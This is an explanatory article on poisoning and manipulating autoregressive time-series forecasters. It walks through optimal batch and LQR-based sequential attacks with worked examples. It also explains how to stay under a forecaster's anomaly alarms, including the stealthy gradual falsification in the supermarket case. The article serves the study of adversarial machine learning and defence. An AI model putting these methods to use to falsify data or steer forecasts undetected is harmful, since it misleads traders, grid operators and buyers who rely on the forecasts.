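# Poisoning autoregressive time-series forecasters by manipulating observed values

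## What is an autoregressive forecaster, and what counts as poisoning one?

An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series from the values just before it. Analysts use such models for prices, electricity demand, web traffic, economic indicators and other quantities recorded hourly, daily or quarterly. The model uses only the recent record, with no theory of what drives the series, so a person who can change that record, or the process behind it, can change the prediction. Some people have reason to do so. A trader gains when the other side of a deal expects the wrong price, and a company's owner gains when a buyer expects its profits to rise.

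Such manipulation is a topic in adversarial machine learning, which studies models whose data is partly controlled by someone with a stake in the output. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, worked out the best way to falsify the values that a forecaster is about to use. Chen and Zhu (2020), in *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, considered an attacker who instead changes the real series as it unfolds.

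### The model and its forecasts

An autoregressive model of order p, or AR(p), has the form

$$x_t = \alpha + \theta_1 x_{t-1} + \theta_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \theta_p x_{t-p} + \omega_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the value at time t, α is a constant, and the weight $\theta_i$ sets how much the value from i steps back counts. The last term, $\omega_t$, is noise, the part of the new value that past values do not determine. The standard assumption is that it is drawn independently at each step, with an average of zero. An analyst estimates the constant and the weights from past data, typically by least squares, and may then keep them fixed for a long time.

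To forecast one step ahead, the analyst puts the last p values into the equation and sets the noise to zero, its average. Forecasting two steps ahead requires a value that does not exist yet, so the analyst usually substitutes the first prediction for it. Repeating this substitution for later steps produces a recursive forecast.

Alfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a record of two days. Their forecaster, Bob, uses an AR(2) with weights 0.5 and −0.6 and no constant. Monday's value was 1, Tuesday's was 2, and he wants the rest of the week:

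- Wednesday: 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4
- Thursday: 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1.0
- Friday: 0.5 × (−1.0) − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.74

By Friday, both inputs to the sum are Bob's own predictions, but Monday's and Tuesday's observed values still determine the answer completely. Once the weights are fixed, a forecast of any length depends only on the last p observed values, so an attacker has very few numbers to target, in this case two.

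How long a disturbance lasts depends on whether the model is stationary. A weakly stationary process has a mean and covariances that stay the same over time, so it wanders around a fixed level and within a steady range. For an AR(1), the condition is that the single weight lie strictly between −1 and 1. For higher orders one has to solve

$$z^p - \theta_1 z^{p-1} - \dots - \theta_p = 0$$

and check that every root lies inside the unit circle of the complex plane. Bob's model gives $z^2 - 0.5z + 0.6 = 0$, with roots 0.25 ± 0.73i, each at a distance of √0.6 ≈ 0.77 from the origin. So his model is stationary, and because the roots are complex, a disturbance swings from positive to negative while it fades, losing a little under a quarter of its size per step on average. His forecasts, carried far enough ahead, settle at zero. An AR(1) with weight 1, by contrast, keeps every shock at full size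 forever, and a larger weight magnifies it. Alfeld and colleagues use only stationary models in their synthetic experiments because practitioners commonly do the same, though their method works without that restriction.

### The environment, the forecaster and the attacker

The environment is the real process that produces the series, such as gas trading, a city's electricity use, or visits to a website. The process may not follow the equation in the forecaster's software, or any equation, and it includes noise that nobody can predict.

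The forecaster has the fitted weights and the reported values, and wants predictions close to what the environment will produce. He never sees the true values independently of those reports, so he cannot work out, even afterwards, how far an attack moved his prediction, as Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017) point out in *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*.

The attacker, called Alice in these papers, has a target forecast, the sequence of predictions she wants Bob to make, and tries to bring his actual predictions as close to it as possible. An attacker may instead want to push the forecast as far as possible from where it would have been, which Alfeld and colleagues call a repulsive attack. Either a weight λ sets how heavily the effort of making changes counts against closeness to the target, or a hard budget β caps the size of the changes. Chen and Zhu's attacker faces the same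 trade-off, since she makes the forecasts follow a target trajectory with as little effort as possible.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the equations of both the environment and the forecaster, while a black-box attacker knows neither and has to estimate them. Chen and Zhu do this by system identification, which means fitting a model of the dynamics to observed behaviour.

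A black-box attacker can quickly learn the coefficients of a linear forecaster. Suppose Alice sees Bob's forecasts of 0.4, −1 and −0.74 for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, and knows that Tuesday's value was 2 and that he uses two past days. Thursday's forecast gives her −1 = 0.4θ₁ + 2θ₂, and Friday's gives −0.74 = −θ₁ + 0.4θ₂. The only solution is θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = −0.6, and she can then use Wednesday's equation to find Monday's value. She still needs data on the series itself to learn how the environment behaves.

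### Three ways to manipulate the forecast

The simplest manipulation changes only the reported values. In this altered record, written δ, Alice sees both true values, then adds one number to Monday's entry and another to Tuesday's at the same time. If she reports Tuesday as 3 instead of 2, Bob's forecasts become 0.9, −1.35 and −1.215. Alfeld and colleagues have in mind someone "cooking the books".

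A nudge, written u, changes the environment itself at one time step. Its effects differ from those of a false report in the steps that follow. Suppose the environment follows a noiseless AR(1) with weight 0.5 and is at zero, and the forecaster uses the same equation. On day 0, Alice either pushes the real value up by 1 or only reports a 1.

| | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real value after a nudge of 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
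| Real value after a misreport of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported value after a misreport of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's forecast on day 0, in either case | – | 0.5 | 0.25 |

On day 0 Bob cannot tell the nudge from the misreport and issues the same forecasts for both, but he can tell them apart a day later. After the nudge, the real value is 0.5, as he predicted, and his next forecast starts from there. After the misreport, the real value is 0, so his prediction was wrong, and with this one-lag model his next forecast returns to zero unless Alice lies again.

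The nudge therefore keeps affecting the series without further action from Alice, and over time it adds 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. She cannot take it back, so whatever remains of it is part of the series she has to steer later. She must also choose each nudge before she knows the noise to come. Finding the sequence of nudges with the lowest total cost is a control problem, which Chen and Zhu solve for linear models with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method for steering a linear system when all costs are quadratic.

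To plan several nudges ahead, Alice also has to keep track of both Bob's equation and the environment's, whereas a misreporter who already has the full record needs only Bob's. If Bob's weight were 0.8 while the environment's stayed at 0.5, he would predict 0.8 and 0.64 after the nudge, but the actual values would be 0.5 and 0.25.

One example in the 2016 paper is a paper mill that turns on heaters to raise its electricity use and so mislead a forecaster of demand. The mill is changing the environment and cannot alter its past use, but the paper's mathematics treats the change as an altered record. That seems a fair approximation only if the extra demand does not affect later demand and the mill can foresee demand between its first change and the forecast. Alfeld and colleagues leave to future work a version in which Alice must fix each day's change before she sees the next day's value, noting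 that she can do no better there than if she could see the whole record in advance. That bound applies to false reports but does not carry over to nudges, which have after-effects in the environment.

The remaining kind of manipulation happens earlier, while the forecaster is still estimating the model's weights. In *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019) imagine Alice selling her company to Bob, who fits an autoregressive model to its past quarterly profits. By moving sales or large purchases from one quarter to another, which may be legal, she can make his model predict growth. If Bob predicts each quarter from the previous two, the third quarter's profit appears in three rows of his regression, once as the value to predict and twice as an input, for the fourth and fifth quarters. One manipulated figure therefore corrupts three rows.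 Because this changes the weights, it affects every forecast Bob makes with them, including forecasts from figures Alice didn't manipulate.

### Why all of this goes by the name of poisoning

In most writing on machine learning, "poisoning" means corrupting the data a model learns from, while "evasion" means changing the input to a finished model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's official taxonomy of such attacks, also lists the two as separate attacks on predictive systems, according to the OECD's summary. By that standard, only the scheme with the quarterly profits is poisoning.

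The 2016 attack and Chen and Zhu's both manipulate a model's inputs while leaving the model fixed. Alfeld and colleagues compare their 2016 attack to a spammer rewriting a message until it gets past a filter, the classic case of evasion. Yet they use "data poisoning" in their title, and in their conclusion they apply the term to an attack on a fixed model. In 2017 they explicitly broadened poisoning to include altering data either during training or on its way into a learned model, while calling their own subject "test-set attacks". In 2019 they distinguished the two more clearly, calling the 2016 attack "deployment-time" and their new one "training time".

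Writers probably use "poisoning" loosely partly because the same time-series data can serve as both forecast input and training data. A spam filter, by contrast, is trained on one set of messages and later sorts another. A price reported today is an input to tomorrow's forecast, and it becomes training data when the forecaster next refits the model. One false price can therefore distort both the forecast and the refitted model, the second perhaps without the attacker intending it. Because "poisoning" can now mean any of several attacks, it helps to say whether the attacker changes the recent record, the environment or the history used to fit the model.

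### Why linear models still matter as victims

Linear autoregression is an old method. People can now instead use foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on many time series that can forecast a new series without being fitted to it. Comparisons from 2026 do not show that foundation models have made linear models obsolete.

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, compared TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter network that Google released on 31 August 2026, with automatic ARIMA and other classical methods. (ARIMA extends the autoregressive model with past forecast errors and with differencing, which removes trends.) They generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, including an AR(1) of weight 0.7, so that no model could have seen the data before, and forecast twelve steps ahead. TimesFM-3 was steadier across settings. Its error never exceeded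 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method reached at least 2.2 times in some setting, mostly where the series covered only two seasonal cycles. With four or more cycles of seasonal ARIMA data, however, automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. Such data suit ARIMA by construction, so the test on 101 real macroeconomic series, observed after the period covered by TimesFM-3's documented training data, is perhaps more telling. It found no statistically significant difference between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods.

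The networks do better in Jerome and Simon (2026), *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, which tests an earlier set of pretrained models (Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama) on 30 benchmark datasets. On 16 datasets, the best network beat every conventional method, however much training data the conventional methods had. On the other 14, a conventional method caught up, and on six of those it needed no more than 5% of the training data. Those six include exchange rates, solar output and wind-farm output, where somebody might well profit from a wrong forecast. The test included ARIMA and three other conventional methods, and each was the best of the four on between 6 and 11 datasets.

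Linear forecasters other than ARIMA also remain competitive. In 2023 Zeng and colleagues showed that DLinear, which applies a single linear layer to the trend and seasonal parts of a series, matched or beat transformer networks on standard benchmarks. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) starts from the observation that simple linear models are still competitive on those benchmarks. These comparisons don't measure how many banks or grid operators use such models, but they do show that someone could reasonably choose one for its accuracy alone. Linear models also need little computation and are easy to inspect.

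Linear models also suit the theory of attacks because the effect of a manipulation can be calculated exactly. The shift a false report causes does not depend on the true values. Reporting Tuesday's value one unit too high moves Bob's three forecasts by 0.5, −0.35 and −0.475 in any week, and reporting it two units too high moves them twice as far. Alice can work out these multipliers from Bob's weights before she sees any data.

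## What is the best attack when past values can all be altered at once?

Together, those multipliers determine everything that a false report can do to Bob's forecasts. In a matrix with one column for each past value (Monday, Tuesday) and one row for each forecast (Wednesday, Thursday, Friday), they are

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -0.6 & 0.5 \\ -0.3 & -0.35 \\ 0.21 & -0.475 \end{bmatrix}$$

Without an attack, the forecasts are M times the true values, x = (1, 2), which gives 0.4, −1 and −0.74. If Alice adds δ to the record, the forecasts become M(x + δ), so she moves them by Mδ. A constant in Bob's equation would not change M, and it would shift the forecasts by the same amounts with or without an attack.

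Alfeld and colleagues build this matrix from the single step that Bob repeats. Their one-step matrix S acts on a column of h values, where h is the number of forecasts. It drops the oldest value and appends the next forecast:

$$S = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -0.6 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

The starting vector is (0, 1, 2), where the zero is a placeholder. Multiplying it by S once gives (1, 2, 0.4), twice gives (2, 0.4, −1), and three times gives (0.4, −1, −0.74), which are Bob's three forecasts. M is the last two columns of S³. For an AR(p) model with h forecasts, M is the last p columns of Sʰ.

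### Which forecasts can Alice produce?

Suppose for now that Alice can report any numbers she likes. She still can't choose all three forecasts freely, because Bob always computes Friday's as 0.5 times Thursday's minus 0.6 times Wednesday's. She can choose any two, and those determine the third. If she wants forecasts of 1 for Wednesday and 0 for Thursday, Friday's has to be −0.6.

She finds the report that does this by running Bob's equation backwards. Thursday's forecast requires 0 = 0.5 × 1 − 0.6 × Tuesday, so she must report about 0.83 for Tuesday. Wednesday's requires 1 = 0.5 × 0.83 − 0.6 × Monday, so she must report about −0.97 for Monday. The true values were 2 for Tuesday and 1 for Monday, so she changes them by −1.17 and −1.97.

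For any AR(p) model whose last weight, $\theta_p$, is not zero, Alice can likewise set the first p forecasts to any values she chooses, and these determine all the later ones. Each backward step divides by $\theta_p$, so if that weight is tiny, she may need enormous alterations to hit all p targets exactly.

Alfeld and colleagues give 1, 10, 10 as an example of a target that Bob's model cannot produce, because forecasts of 1 for Wednesday and 10 for Thursday lead to 4.4 for Friday. The nearest forecasts Alice can achieve are about −1.09, 11.74 and 6.52. They miss her target by a straight-line distance of 4.4, which Alfeld and colleagues call her disappointment. More effort would not reduce it, because it comes from the structure of Bob's model. To get even that close, Alice would have to report about −15 for Monday and −20 for Tuesday, which Bob would presumably notice because the series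 usually stays near zero.

An attacker who targets fewer forecasts can usually make smaller changes. If Alice only wants Wednesday's forecast to be 1, infinitely many pairs of changes to Monday's and Tuesday's values will work. The smallest pair lowers Monday by 0.59 and raises Tuesday by 0.49, and is about a third of the size of the pair that also made Thursday's forecast 0.

### Trading closeness against effort

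Alice may accept forecasts that narrowly miss her target t if that saves her effort. To find the best compromise, she needs to measure how far the forecasts are from t. Alfeld and colleagues use a weighted squared distance, in which a matrix W sets how much she cares about each day. If W is the identity matrix, every day counts equally. Changing Friday's diagonal entry to 2 would make Friday's squared error count double.

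Let r = Mx − t be the gap between the honest forecasts and the target. After the attack the gap is r + Mδ, and the distance is

$$(r + M\delta)^\top W (r + M\delta) = \delta^\top Q\,\delta + 2c^\top\delta + r^\top W r$$

where

$$Q = M^\top W M, \qquad c = M^\top W r$$

The matrix Q depends only on Bob's weights and Alice's priorities, while the vector c also depends on the gap she has to close. Alice can drop the last term, which does not involve δ, and halve the rest without changing which δ is best. That leaves ½δᵀQδ + cᵀδ, a quadratic function whose only local minimum is its lowest value.

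For an attacker who pays for her changes, Alfeld and colleagues add an effort cost λδᵀHδ, where λ is the weight on effort and the matrix H sets the relative price of changing each day's value. At the best δ the derivative is zero:

$$Q\delta + c + 2\lambda H\delta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta = -(Q + 2\lambda H)^{-1}c$$

The formula has 2λ because this objective weighs the effort against half the squared distance. If the objective used the full squared distance, the formula would have λ instead, so the same value of λ sets a different trade-off in each version.

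Here is what the formula gives for the target of 1, 0 and −0.6, when all days matter equally and cost the same to change:

| λ | Change to Monday | Change to Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Squared distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (effort is free) | −1.97 | −1.17 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.15 | −0.57 | 0.81 | −0.45 | −0.71 | 0.26 |
| 1 | −0.26 | −0.07 | 0.52 | −0.90 | −0.76 | 1.06 |
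| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | −1.00 | −0.74 | 1.38 |

At λ = 0.1, Alice removes about four-fifths of the squared distance, and the sum of her squared changes is less than a third of what a perfect hit requires. A forecaster who assumes that an attacker will hit her target exactly may therefore look for larger alterations than a sensible attacker would make.

### How real limits become constraints

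Many attackers face a hard limit on how they can alter values, rather than a penalty for altering them. Alfeld and colleagues write such limits as linear inequalities, Gδ ≤ g, and minimise ½δᵀQδ + cᵀδ subject to them. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably.

One of their attackers controls a botnet, a collection of hijacked computers, and sends fake visits to a website whose traffic Bob forecasts. She can add at most β visits a day and cannot remove real ones, so each day's change must satisfy 0 ≤ δᵢ ≤ β. Whether she can move the forecasts closer to her target depends on the target's direction. Suppose the two-day example describes traffic, in thousands of visits above or below its usual level. Steering the forecasts towards 1, 0 and −0.6 required lowering both days' values. She can only raise them, and every possible addition takes the forecasts further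 from the target, so her best attack is to do nothing, however many computers she has.

For the opposite target of −0.2, −2 and −0.88, she would have to add 1.97 to Monday and 1.17 to Tuesday. With a cap of 1 per day, the quadratic program adds 1 to Monday and 0.69 to Tuesday, which leaves a squared distance of 0.33. Trimming both changes to 1 would leave 0.39. Because the cap limits her change to Monday, the best change to Tuesday is different too, so she cannot find the best attack by trimming the unlimited one.

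Another attacker trades natural gas and has a fixed stock of it, which she can use to inflate past figures such as apparent demand. She can't use the same gas on two days, so the changes must be non-negative and add up to no more than her stock, β. With a stock of 1 and the same opposite target, she would use 0.84 on Monday and 0.16 on Tuesday, and the squared distance would fall from 1.38 to 0.57.

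The paper mill with the heaters can also lower its electricity use by making less paper. There is no fixed limit on how much it can change its use, but it pays for changes in either direction, so the closed formula applies. Alfeld and colleagues assume that using an extra kilowatt-hour costs the mill as much as using one less, and they treat the quadratic cost as an approximation. Companies do make calculations of this kind. *The high costs of Internet convenience* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2012) reports that Microsoft burned extra power at a data centre in December 2011 because about $70,000 of electricity could spare it a $210,000 penalty for using less than it had forecast.

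All three attackers are limited by their abilities or resources, but Alice may care more about whether Bob notices. Limiting the size of her changes is a rough way to keep them hidden. Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, argues that it can work poorly, because even small changes produce a visible break in the series if they all go in the same direction. He simulated a supermarket that forecasts its weekend sales and monitors how well its model has been predicting. An attacker falsifies three weeks of sales figures to make the supermarket order 116 units of a product instead of 136. The smallest falsification that achieved this would have set off the monitor, but the one chosen to be least likely to set it off lowered sales gradually over three weekends and went undetected. This shows that the smallest attack and the stealthiest attack can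 be different, though it is a single simulated case and uses a Bayesian model of sales counts instead of an AR(p).

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, drop the size limit. Their attacker may change the data by any amount as long as the forecaster's alarm goes off no more often than it does on unaltered data. They consider this more realistic because, they argue, the risk of detection is usually what limits real attackers, but they offer no evidence about real attackers.

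The 2016 method can handle some alarms of this kind. Suppose Bob flags any reported value that differs from his prediction for that day by more than a set amount. Both the report and the prediction are linear in δ, so Alice can add the alarm's limit to her list of inequalities and compute the best attack that doesn't trigger it. Naveiro's monitor, which accumulates evidence over several days, is not linear, so he had to use a heuristic search.

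Naveiro's attacker also has a different aim, which is to change a decision regardless of the exact forecast. When the forecaster is linear, this often makes the attacker's problem easier. If Bob acts whenever Wednesday's forecast reaches 1, Alice only needs the small changes of −0.59 and +0.49 worked out above.

### How much does the optimal attack gain over a crude one?

Solving a quadratic program takes little computing, but Alice has to know Bob's weights and set the problem up correctly. Alfeld and colleagues tested whether this is worthwhile by comparing the optimal attack with two simpler ones. The random attack tries 100 sets of changes and keeps the best. The greedy attack adjusts one value at a time, starting with the most recent because it enters the most forecasts directly. It chooses the best change to that value alone, then moves to the value before it, and never revises a change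 it has already made.

In the two-day example, with no limit on the changes, the greedy attack first lowers Tuesday's value by only 0.19, because changing that value alone helps little. It then lowers Monday's by 1.39, leaving a squared distance of 0.40. The optimal attack reduces this distance to zero by lowering Tuesday's value by 1.17, which helps only in combination with a large change to Monday's.

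In their first experiment, Alfeld and colleagues drew four stationary AR(5) models with random weights and, for each model, 1,000 random targets seven steps long. The attacker could move each of the last five values up or down by at most 1/3. The noise in the series had a standard deviation of 1, so the alterations were small compared with ordinary fluctuations.

The optimal attack always did best, as it must, but its margin varied by model. The greedy attack tended to do worse than the random one on the first model and better on the second, and neither was clearly better on the other two. Alfeld and colleagues thought it was unclear from these four models alone whether the optimal attack gained much.

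Alice's disappointment, by contrast, had much the same distribution for all four models. The targets are spread evenly in all directions in seven dimensions, while the achievable forecasts fill a flat region of five, so the squared distance from a target to that region averages 7 − 5 = 2 for any AR(5). With horizon h and model order p, the average for targets drawn this way is h − p. It therefore grows with the horizon and shrinks as the order rises, because a higher-order model gives Alice more past values to alter.

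Four models are too few to generalise from, so the second experiment used 1,000, with one target each. This time the optimal attack clearly beat both others, and the greedy attack was slightly better than the random one in both mean and median. However, Alfeld and colleagues left out the worst 5% of results when comparing the attacks, because a few were extremely bad. The random attack was also a weak baseline, since 100 tries spread over five values amount to only about two and a half settings per value. The comparison with the greedy attack is more informative, and it suggests that an attacker who ignores how her changes combine usually does worse.

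### A test on natural gas prices

Alfeld and colleagues then used real data, the daily settlement prices of US natural gas in 2014. They subtracted the average, fitted an AR(5) by the Yule–Walker method, which sets the weights to match the correlations between each value and earlier ones, and forecast ten days ahead from mid-September. One attacker, Alice High, wanted the forecast to be flat except for spikes of 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days. Another, Alice Low, wanted dips of the same size instead. Both had a total budget of 0.1 over the five past values, and neither could lower any of them.

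The attackers were meant to care mostly about the two spike days, with a weight of 1 on those and 0.1 on the rest. The paper gives the full weight to days 0 and 9, but the spikes fall on days 4 and 9 when counting from zero, so the 0 is probably a typo.

Alice High produced both spikes, and her forecast came close to the best achievable. It did not follow her target closely between the spikes, but those days had low weights. Alice Low produced the second dip but did less well on the first.

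The two differ because of their constraints. Some set of past values would have produced the first dip, since the nearest achievable forecast contains it, but Alice Low could not reach those values by adding alone. To lower a forecast, she has to add to a day whose multiplier for that forecast is negative, as when a higher Tuesday lowers Bob's Thursday forecast, and a model may have few sizable negative multipliers. Someone who can only increase past values may therefore find it much easier to raise Bob's forecasts than to lower them.

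The result shows that a small total change can put two spikes into a forecast of a real price series. However, it covers only one series and one forecast date, and Alfeld and colleagues present it as a plot without numerical errors. They did not alter actual market data or test how a false forecast would affect the price itself.

Using the same gas prices, Alfeld and colleagues also varied β, the most the attacker could change each value up or down. They tried 1,000 targets for limits between 0.5 and 0. When the limit was large, the greedy attack was somewhat worse than the optimal one but still close. They suspect that a large limit lets the greedy attack make bigger early mistakes, which later changes cannot repair. As the limit tightened, the greedy attack caught up. The random attack also improved relative to the optimal one because it had fewer possibilities to search.

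The greedy attack did much better here than in the experiment with 1,000 random models, probably in part because daily prices behave roughly like a random walk. The latest value largely determines the forecast, so an attacker who changes that value first achieves most of the possible effect. On such a series, a forecaster is not much safer when the attacker lacks the mathematics to work out the best attack. Reducing β helps against all of these attackers, and Alfeld and colleagues suggest that Bob might do this by imposing harsher penalties or inspecting the data more carefully.

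### What Alice has to know

The 2016 attacker knows Bob's weights and all p true values before she alters any of the values. This is a strong assumption for an attacker who must report a value every day, though in some cases it matters less than one might expect.

If nothing limits her changes, the true values don't matter. To get forecasts of 1 and 0, Alice reports −0.97 for Monday and 0.83 for Tuesday whatever happened, and she can file Monday's figure before Tuesday begins. If she wants to move the forecasts by certain amounts rather than to certain levels, she knows in advance the gap she has to close, so she can choose the best δ without knowing the true values, unless her limits depend on the data (reported sales, for example, cannot fall below zero).

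Seeing all the true values before changing any helps an attacker who has a fixed target and must limit her changes. With λ = 0.1, the best change to Monday's value is −1.15 if Tuesday's true value is 2, but −1.02 if it is 3. If Alice has to file on Monday, she must choose without knowing Tuesday's value. The attacker in Chen and Zhu's study acts in sequence and faces this difficulty at every step.

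## What is the best attack when the series must be nudged step by step?

Chen and Zhu call an attack "batch" if the attacker makes all her changes at once, and "sequential" if she acts repeatedly over time. Their own attacker is sequential. Each day she sees the latest value of the series and then chooses one nudge. Because the series is noisy, she needs an attack policy, a rule that gives the best nudge for the current state of the series, rather than a list of nudges fixed in advance.

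Engineers solve problems of this kind when they steer aircraft or run chemical reactors, and researchers have applied their methods to attacks on machine learning. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) considers a learner that updates its model after every training item. The attacker steers the model by choosing the items. Her objective includes a running cost for the effort of preparing each item and a terminal cost that depends on the final model. In Chen and Zhu's attack, the model stays fixed and she steers the series instead. Her objective again includes a running cost, because every forecast that misses its target counts against her.

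### The environment, the forecasts and the cost

Chen and Zhu collect everything that matters about the series on day t in a column of numbers, the state. It contains a 1, which carries the constant in the equations, followed by the last p values with the newest first. When the environment is linear, the state changes from one day to the next by

$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = A\mathbf{x}_t + B(u_t + w_t)$$

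The matrix A holds the environment's constant and weights. Alice's nudge is $u_t$, and $w_t$ is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The column B is (0, 1, 0, …, 0), so the nudge and the noise are added only to the newest value. The nudge Alice chooses on day t therefore first appears in the value for day t + 1.

Bob's forecasts come from a matrix C with the same layout as A but with his own constant and weights. For the AR(2) with weights 0.5 and −0.6 it is

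$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & -0.6 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

C serves the same purpose as the matrix S in the 2016 attack. Tuesday's state is (1, 2, 1), and multiplying it by C gives (1, 0.4, 2), whose second entry, 0.4, is the forecast for Wednesday. Each further multiplication by C moves the forecast one day ahead, so the forecast for h days ahead is the second entry of $C^h\mathbf{x}_t$.

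The environment's equation and Bob's can use different numbers of past values. In that case, the state can hold as many past values as the longer equation uses, and the shorter equation can have a weight of zero on the extra values.

Alice has a target for each forecast she cares about. Suppose she cares only about the forecasts that Bob makes each day for the following day, up to day T. Her expected cost is then

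$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (C\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{y}^\dagger_t)^\top Q_t\, (C\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{y}^\dagger_t) + \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} u_t^2\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{y}^\dagger_t$ contains the target for the forecast Bob makes on day t. The matrix $Q_t$ plays the same role as W in the 2016 attack. In its simplest form it has a single non-zero entry, so each term of the first sum is a weight between 0 and 1 times the squared difference between forecast and target. That sum starts on day 1 because Alice's first nudge comes too late to change the forecast made on day 0. The second sum is her effort, weighted by λ.

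### Working backwards from the last day

To choose today's nudge well, Alice needs to know how tomorrow's state will affect her later costs. She can work this out by starting at the end, where no later costs remain, and moving back one day at a time.

Let $V_t(\mathbf{x})$ be the lowest expected cost she can achieve from day t onwards if the state is then **x**. Control theorists call this the value function. On day T nothing is left to pay for, so $V_T = 0$. Suppose she already knows tomorrow's value function and that it is quadratic:

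$$V_{t+1}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x}^\top P_{t+1}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{q}_{t+1}^\top\mathbf{x} + r_{t+1}$$

This holds on day T, with P, **q** and r all zero. Today she wants the nudge that minimises its own cost, λu², plus the expected value of $V_{t+1}$ at tomorrow's state, $A\mathbf{x} + B(u + w)$. When she multiplies this out, every term that contains w only once averages to zero. The terms that contain u are

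$$(\lambda + B^\top P_{t+1}B)\,u^2 + (2B^\top P_{t+1}A\mathbf{x} + B^\top\mathbf{q}_{t+1})\,u$$

This is an ordinary quadratic in one number, and its minimum is at

$$u_t = -\frac{2B^\top P_{t+1}A\mathbf{x}_t + B^\top\mathbf{q}_{t+1}}{2(\lambda + B^\top P_{t+1}B)}$$

This is Alice's optimal policy. It is linear in the state plus a constant, because the derivative of a quadratic is linear. The constant comes from **q** and reflects her targets, and the part that depends on the state corrects for where the series is. Since B's only nonzero entry is a 1, $B^\top P_{t+1}B$ is one entry of P. It measures how steeply her later costs rise as tomorrow's value moves away from its best level.

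To go back another day, she needs today's value function. It is the cost of today's missed target, plus tomorrow's value function at the state she expects, plus a charge for noise, minus the amount that the best nudge saves. For a quadratic au² + bu, that saving is b²/4a. Writing s for $\lambda + B^\top P_{t+1}B$ and collecting terms gives

$$P_t = C^\top Q_t C + A^\top P_{t+1}A - \frac{A^\top P_{t+1}B\,B^\top P_{t+1}A}{s}$$

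$$\mathbf{q}_t = -2C^\top Q_t\mathbf{y}^\dagger_t + A^\top\mathbf{q}_{t+1} - \frac{A^\top P_{t+1}B\,B^\top\mathbf{q}_{t+1}}{s}$$

$$r_t = \mathbf{y}_t^{\dagger\top}Q_t\mathbf{y}^\dagger_t + r_{t+1} + \sigma^2B^\top P_{t+1}B - \frac{(B^\top\mathbf{q}_{t+1})^2}{4s}$$

Today's value function is therefore quadratic too, so the same step works for the day before. Alice can compute every P and **q** before the attack begins. Each day's nudge then takes one multiplication and one addition.

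Chen and Zhu combine the last two terms of P into an equivalent expression with a matrix inverse, $A^\top(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}P_{t+1}BB^\top)^{-1}P_{t+1}A$. In their appendix, the recursion for r has a plus sign before the term in **q** squared, where the derivation gives a minus. This doesn't affect the attack, because r does not appear in the policy. The HTML version of the paper also has $CA^\top Q C$ as the first term of P, where the derivation gives $C^\top Q C$. Using the HTML version's term would produce the wrong nudges.

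The formula always sets the last nudge, on day T − 1, to zero because $P_T$ and $\mathbf{q}_T$ are zero. That nudge would change the value on day T, but by then Bob has already made every forecast Alice cares about, so the effort would be wasted.

### A worked example with two nudges

The simplest case has one past value and no constant, so every matrix is a single number. Suppose the environment follows 0.5x + u, without noise for now, while Bob forecasts with 0.6x. The series starts at 0 on day 0. Alice wants Bob to predict 1 on day 1 and again on day 2, her effort is weighted by λ = 0.1, and T = 3.

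On day 2 the only cost left is the miss of that day's forecast, (0.6x − 1)², which multiplies out to 0.36x² − 1.2x + 1. So P = 0.36, q = −1.2 and r = 1. The formula then gives Alice's policy for day 1:

$$u_1 = \frac{1.2 - 0.36x_1}{2(0.1 + 0.36)} \approx 1.304 - 0.391x_1$$

If the series is at 0 on day 1, she adds 1.304. If it is higher, she adds less, and above 3.33 she pushes it down. At 3.33 she adds nothing, because the environment would carry the series to 1.67 on its own and Bob's forecast would then be exactly 1.

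Running the recursions back one more day gives P = 0.380, q = −1.330 and r = 1.217 for day 1. The series starts at 0, so the first nudge is just the constant term in the policy, 1.330/(2 × 0.480) = 1.387. That moves the series to 1.387, so the policy for day 1 gives a second nudge of 0.762.

A greedy attacker would choose each nudge to minimise the sum of its own cost and the next forecast's squared miss, ignoring what comes after. The three possibilities compare as follows:

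| | First nudge | Second nudge | Forecast on day 1 | Forecast on day 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Greedy | 1.304 | 0.794 | 0.783 | 0.868 | 0.298 |
| LQR | 1.387 | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.873 | 0.295 |

The LQR attacker pushes harder at first because half of that push will still be in the series a day later, reducing the effort she needs for the second nudge. The greedy attacker ignores this carryover, but does only about 1% worse in total here. Over a long attack on the same system, the gap widens to about 5% a day, with the LQR attacker holding Bob's forecast at 0.935 and the greedy attacker at 0.878.

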